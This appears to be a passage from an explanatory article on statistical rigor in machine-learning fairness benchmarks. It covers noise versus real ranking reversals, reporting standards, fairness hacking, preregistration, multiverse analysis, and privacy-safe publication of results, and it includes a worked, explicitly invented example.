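All scenarios from one source share the source effect, so ten versions of Folktables cannot outweigh nine unrelated datasets. The model estimates variation at all levels jointly and pulls noisy scenario results toward the overall average. It also keeps the size of the differences between methods, which ranks discard, and can estimate the probability that method A beats method B on a new source. Researchers can add characteristics of the data, such as the gap in base rates, to see whether they explain where method A does well.

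With only three or four sources, the estimate of the variation between them is little more than a guess. The model also assumes the sources are a random sample of the datasets that matter, but researchers mostly used datasets that were publicly available.

### No general winner, or too much noise?

The ranking of methods may change between datasets for two reasons. Different methods may be best on different data, in which case benchmark designers should identify the conditions under which each method works instead of looking for a single winner. Or the order may be fairly stable, but small groups, faulty labels and too few runs make it hard to detect.

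Some rankings clearly do reverse between datasets. In *VB-Mitigator*, DI beat EnD by 38.6 points on UrbanCars and 30.3 on CelebA, but lost to it by 3.1 on Waterbirds. Reported variation between seeds was at most 4 points for either method. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that EnD fails on UrbanCars because it was designed for one misleading cue and UrbanCars has two. That cannot fully explain the result, because EnD also did badly on CelebA, which has only one misleading cue.

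Simson and colleagues looked for such conditions systematically. They trained random forests to predict how much each intervention would change the scores from a scenario's characteristics, and the forests explained much of the variation. For equalized odds, how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute was important for every method. The gap in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial debiasing, the share of binary and integer columns mattered more.

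This result is promising, but it does not yet show which method to choose for a given dataset. If the other features barely reveal a person's group, a model that relies on them can hardly treat the groups differently, so an intervention has little to remove. How well the features reveal group may therefore mostly indicate where a disparity exists, not which method removes it best. The corpus also contains several versions of the same data, so a fair test of the forests would have to hold out all versions from the same source together.

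There is also good evidence for noise. Tan and colleagues used validation data to sort the chosen models into four categories, such as "better for both groups" and "worse for both groups", then repeated the sorting on test data. The category stayed the same in only 49 of 90 cases. Choosing models by their validation results would account for some of the changes. Still, a category that often changes on new images from the same dataset is unlikely to hold on a different dataset.

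Small test groups can also reverse rankings. DI led MAVias by 5.3 points on UrbanCars, but the worst group there may have had only 125 images, in which case the lead amounts to about seven images. Every average except DI's is a multiple of 0.16, as five runs on a group of that size would give. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, adversarial debiasing had the largest equal opportunity difference of the eight conventional methods on three tasks and the smallest on credit card data grouped by age. The baseline's gap there was only 3 points, so the methods had little disparity to reduce.

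Repeating the ranking within each scenario, with new seeds and different people, would help to show whether rankings differ between scenarios because of noise or because the methods' relative performance depends on the data. Let r_within be the average correlation between two such rankings of the same scenario, and r_between the average correlation between rankings from different scenarios. The ratio r_between / r_within roughly estimates how well rankings from different scenarios would agree without noise. If r_between is 0.2 and r_within is 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, and the order of the methods really does depend on the data. If r_within is instead 0.25, the ratio is 0.8, so the order is mostly stable and most of the disagreement is noise. The published FairGround ranks combine both kinds of variation, but its five seeds per scenario would allow a first estimate of r_within, which would be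 somewhat too high because the splits share people. Folktables is large enough to provide samples with no people in common.

If noise is the main reason rankings differ between scenarios, the rankings should also agree more once researchers drop scenarios without a stable baseline disparity, using a rule fixed before they see any rankings. If the best method depends on conditions, a rule that picks a method from a dataset's characteristics should do better on new sources than always using the method with the best average. Changing one condition at a time would give even stronger evidence. For example, researchers could vary only the batch size to test the suggestion that HSIC needs large batches.

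Some findings may carry over to new data even if the order of methods does not. For example, Chen and colleagues found the zero-sum pattern on tabular data with all eight of their methods. A developer can expect that pattern with more confidence than any particular ranking. They can then compare a few candidate methods on the data they will use.

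## What a benchmark has to report

Suppose the gap in true positive rates between groups is 0.04 for one method and 0.07 for another. To judge whether this difference would appear again with new seeds and new people, a reader needs the number of people behind each rate, the variation between runs and the number of comparisons the researchers tried. To judge whether it is large enough to matter, the reader also needs each group's rates and the smallest difference that would be important in practice. If a lending test set contains 60 members of the smaller group who would repay, a difference of 0.03 amounts to fewer than two people.

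### What papers report now

Most fairness papers leave out some of what a benchmark has to report. Qian and colleagues searched 24,186 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found 32 on the fairness of deep-learning systems. Only 11 of them (34.4%) used several identical training runs, and only four had a replication package that worked. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 324 publications with experiments, on all kinds of classifiers. Of these, 232 described the data split and 143 (44%) gave the number of runs. Two-thirds of those 143 used five or ten runs. Readers cannot tell whether the other 181 used one run or many.

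More recent surveys of neighboring fields show that reporting there is no better. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), more than half of the papers at a major medical imaging conference in 2023 reported no uncertainty. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined 101 studies and found that the most common number of repetitions was one.

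A ± value helps only if readers can tell what variation it measures. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compares models that are pretrained on many tables and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. It averages each model's results over 120 tasks. FairPFN, an earlier model, had the lowest demographic parity difference, printed in bold as 0.043 ± 0.07. The fairest version of the paper's own model, FairTFM, had 0.059 ± 0.14. The caption describes the ± values as standard deviations over three random seeds, but 0.14 is too large for that. A demographic parity difference cannot be negative, and three nonnegative numbers with an average of 0.059 have a standard deviation of at most √3 × 0.059, or 0.10. The ± probably includes variation between the 120 tasks.

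If so, and if the tasks can be treated as independent, the two averages would have standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.013. The difference of 0.016 would then be only 1.1 standard errors, too small to show which model is better. Comparing the models task by task might show this, but the table has only averages. Kenfack and colleagues released their trained models and scripts, so others can make that comparison.

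### Selective reporting

Reporting one result completely is not enough if the researchers chose it from many. If they could choose among three metrics, two sensitive attributes, two thresholds and two row filters, they had 24 possible analyses. Even if an intervention has no effect, 24 independent analyses have a 71% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Real analyses use data from the same people, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. In the audit of defect prediction, the median study with significance tests included 24, and 18 of the 46 studies did not correct for multiple testing.

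*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this freedom. Someone can keep one metric and add or drop sensitive attributes until the result is convenient, or keep one attribute and switch metrics. The paper demonstrates both with a model that predicts how much medical care people use, using data from a US survey of medical spending. When race was the sensitive attribute, eight of the 12 metrics indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. That count seems to use only the direction of each gap, so some gaps may be close to zero.

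The usual way to correct for testing many attributes is to widen the intervals. The survey data have 134 binary attributes, so Meding and Hagendorff divided the 5% significance level by 134. The table gives the gaps by race in percentage points.

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
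| Demographic parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

After the correction, only the demographic parity gap is still significant. The correction reduces false findings of unfairness, but a company that wants to hide a disparity could add irrelevant attributes to widen every interval, or test so few people that no gap is significant. Race is an obvious attribute to check, and there is little reason to correct its result for 133 others. If the benchmark fixed a list of three protected attributes in advance, the interval for the error-rate gap would be 1.9 to 10.9 points, which excludes zero. A claim that a model is fair should also rest on an equivalence test, because a small sample makes that test harder to pass.

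Evaluation choices can produce a favorable score even when the metric stays the same. In the second part of their multiverse analysis, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern calculated the equalized odds difference of each of their 61,440 trained models in 28 ways. They compared either all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 on the full data with separate groups, but a perfect 0 in another of the 28 evaluations.

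Tiny groups probably cause much of this range, as in the first part of the analysis. A minimum group size would reduce the problem, but it would not stop anyone from merging the minority groups, which Simson, Pfisterer and Kern found could consistently mask unequal treatment.

### Preregistration and multiverse reporting

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, metrics and analysis plan before they run it, so readers can check whether the reported metric was the planned one. Meding and Hagendorff recommend preregistration for fairness research, along with clear labels for exploratory results. El Kacemi and colleagues describe their hypotheses as preregistered. They reported as their main fairness result that the debiasing method had missed the threshold they set in advance, instead of looking for a metric that had improved.

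Preregistration takes time, and a plan written too early may name a metric on which the baseline has no stable disparity. A pilot on separate data reduces that risk. Preregistration is also weaker evidence on a dataset as familiar as Adult, because researchers already know roughly what to expect and may have run the experiment before registering it. Researchers should be free to depart from the plan if they report both the planned and the revised analysis.

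A multiverse analysis reduces dependence on one plan by showing results under every defensible combination of choices. Running a random 1% of the combinations saves most of the computing and identifies the most important choices, but it does not reliably rank the minor ones, as its rank correlation with the full analysis was only 0.53. Recalculating scores for existing models takes much less computing because it requires no retraining.

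Someone also has to decide which combinations are defensible, a weakness of the method that more computing cannot fix. A developer could add many combinations under which almost any model looks fair. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern warn against using the analysis to search for the best score. A benchmark also needs a different summary from theirs, because scores can vary widely without changing the ranking if two methods' scores rise and fall together. It is more useful to report the number of combinations in which the intervention has a smaller gap than the baseline. A count of 26 out of 28 would mean that the conclusion hardly depends on the choices, while a count of 15 would mean that it depends on them heavily.

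For most benchmarks, the best compromise is to preregister one primary analysis and publish it with a multiverse analysis of the evaluation choices, which takes little compute. Full retraining under many pipelines is worth the compute mainly when a result will influence a real decision.

### The contents of a report

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* requires any experiment to report at least the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the code, and the tuning procedure for every method, including baselines. A fairness benchmark has to report more because its scores depend on groups.

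| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Data | The exact version and preparation, and the number of people in each combination of group and label |
| Primary metric | The formula, the groups, the reason for the choice and the smallest difference that matters |
| Group rates | Selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for every group, beside any gap |
| Runs | The result of each run, with its seeds |
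| Randomness | Which sources changed between runs (split, initial weights, data order, tuning) and which stayed fixed |
| Tuning | The search ranges, the budget for each method and the rule for choosing a setting |
| Failures | How many runs failed, why, and how the averages treat them |
| Intervals | What the ± means, how the researchers calculated it and any correction for multiple comparisons |
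| Code and environment | A script that leads from the original file to the published table, with software versions, hardware and numerical precision |

The run results take little space. A file can have one row for each method, run and group, with the four counts of the confusion matrix. Eight methods with ten runs and two groups need 160 rows. A reader can use these counts to calculate any group metric based on decisions, including those the researchers did not choose.

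A benchmark should report failed runs separately because leaving them out can create a false improvement. Suppose the baseline has a gap of 4 points on eight splits and 14 points on two difficult ones, for an average of 6. An intervention that has no effect but crashes on the two difficult splits will average 4 points and appear fairer. Researchers should publish the number of failures and compare the methods on the splits that both completed. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) praises one team for going further and sharing output files that let others reproduce every warning message.

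Code matters because a written description rarely covers every detail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes attempts to reproduce 22 articles, which succeeded for six of the seven that had shared both code and data. The problems most strongly linked to whether an attempt succeeded included a mismatch between the described dataset and the one online, unstated random seeds, and missing information about how the data was split. Cooper and colleagues tried to reproduce many well-cited theoretical papers on fairness and almost always failed because the code was unavailable.

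### Existing templates

Several templates cover parts of such a report. Datasheets describe datasets, and model cards describe trained models. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, created an equivalent for debiasing methods. They had checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five software packages, and for 13 they found no clear statement of which combinations of sensitive attributes the method accepts.

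A BiMi Sheet describes one version of a method's software. Its six sections cover metadata, the method, its place in the training pipeline, the type of fairness it enforces, the constraints of the implementation and the datasets used to test it. Most sections combine free text with searchable labels, which a developer could use to find, for example, a post-processing method that handles several attributes. The public website started with 24 sheets.

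The sheets help researchers choose which methods to compare, but they don't document a comparison. Results go into free text, and the template has no separate fields for the number of runs, the seeds or the intervals. If it had them, researchers could search for methods whose results come from, say, at least ten runs.

Conference checklists come closer to documenting an experiment. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) includes the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Under these guidelines, authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture, how the bars were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, also requires uncertainty estimates and recommends them over significance tests alone.

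Authors can complete a checklist by answering "no", so a completed checklist does not guarantee good evidence. In the checklist printed with *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), the authors confirm that they state the number of runs but answer "no" on statistical tests. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), a fairness study on Adult, provides its protocol and complete result tables but no public code. NeurIPS permits this unless code is central to the contribution, and gives a new open-source benchmark as an example.

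### One row, rewritten

Here is an invented result in a common format.

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.8% | 0.11 |
| Method X | 84.6% | **0.02** |

The row with the bold figure, which suggests that Method X removes most of the disparity with almost no loss in performance, comes from the first of ten runs. For each run, the researchers randomly split the same 4,000 loan applicants, setting aside 1,000 for testing. Each test set included 400 people who would repay in group A and 60 in group B. Both methods used the same splits. A fuller version reports all ten runs, with differences in percentage points.

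| | Baseline | Method X | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group A (400 repayers) | 80.0% | 79.5% | −0.5 (−3.1 to 2.1) |
| True positive rate, group B (60 repayers) | 70.0% | 73.5% | 3.5 (−3.6 to 10.6) |
| Gap, A minus B | 10.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 (−10.4 to 2.4) |
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 84.3% | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Completed runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | |

The note below the table would read:

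"Before training, we chose the gap in true positive rate as the primary metric because refusing people who would repay is the main harm. We considered a reduction of 3 points meaningful. Each run had a new split, new initial weights and a new data order. We tried 50 settings per method on validation data. The intervals account for the overlap between splits. The changes in the gap were −9, 1, −6, −3, −11, 2, −4, −7, 0 and −3 points."

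The bold type is gone because the interval includes zero. Without the correction for overlapping splits, the interval would have run from −7.1 to −0.9, suggesting a clear improvement. The group rates also show that the effect amounts to only a few people. In an average test set, Method X approved about two more repayers in group B and two fewer in group A.

The text should then state what the row supports: "On this dataset, Method X reduced the average gap by 4 points, but the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point reduction to a 2-point increase, and a loss of more than one point of accuracy is unlikely." This is less impressive than "Method X achieves the best fairness", but a developer can conclude from it that the method is worth testing on more people from group B and that there is no good reason yet to adopt it.

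### Publishing results without exposing people

The most useful file for other researchers would contain the group, label and prediction for every person in the test set, in every run. With it, they could recalculate any interval, compare the methods person by person and measure self-consistency. Publishing this file adds little risk for a public dataset such as Folktables, because the records are already available. For hospital or bank records, it could reveal a diagnosis, an unpaid loan or a refusal to anyone who can work out which row belongs to whom. Removing names is not enough if age, race and outcome together identify a person.

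Counts are safer to publish than individual predictions and preserve most of the information. To compare two methods on the same people, a reader needs only four counts for each group and label: how many people both methods approved, only the first approved, only the second approved, and both refused. For self-consistency, researchers can train ten models on one split and publish how many people in each group got each number of approvals, from zero to ten.

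Counts can still expose someone in a small group. If a bank reports that it approved 42 of 60 repayers in group B, and elsewhere that it approved 42 of the 59 who are under 65, anyone who knows the one repayer aged 65 or over learns that the bank refused that person. Researchers therefore sometimes hide small counts or drop small groups. They can also add random noise to the counts, but an error of three people changes a rate by five percentage points in a group of 60, compared with less than one in a group of 400.

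These protections remove the most information about the groups a fairness benchmark most needs to examine. If researchers must hide a group's results, they should still say the group exists and give its approximate size, so that nobody mistakes the missing results for evidence of equal treatment. They can also keep the individual predictions in a secure environment, where approved researchers run their own analyses and take out only checked summaries. The public code should then include a small artificial dataset in the same format, so that others can at least confirm the program runs.
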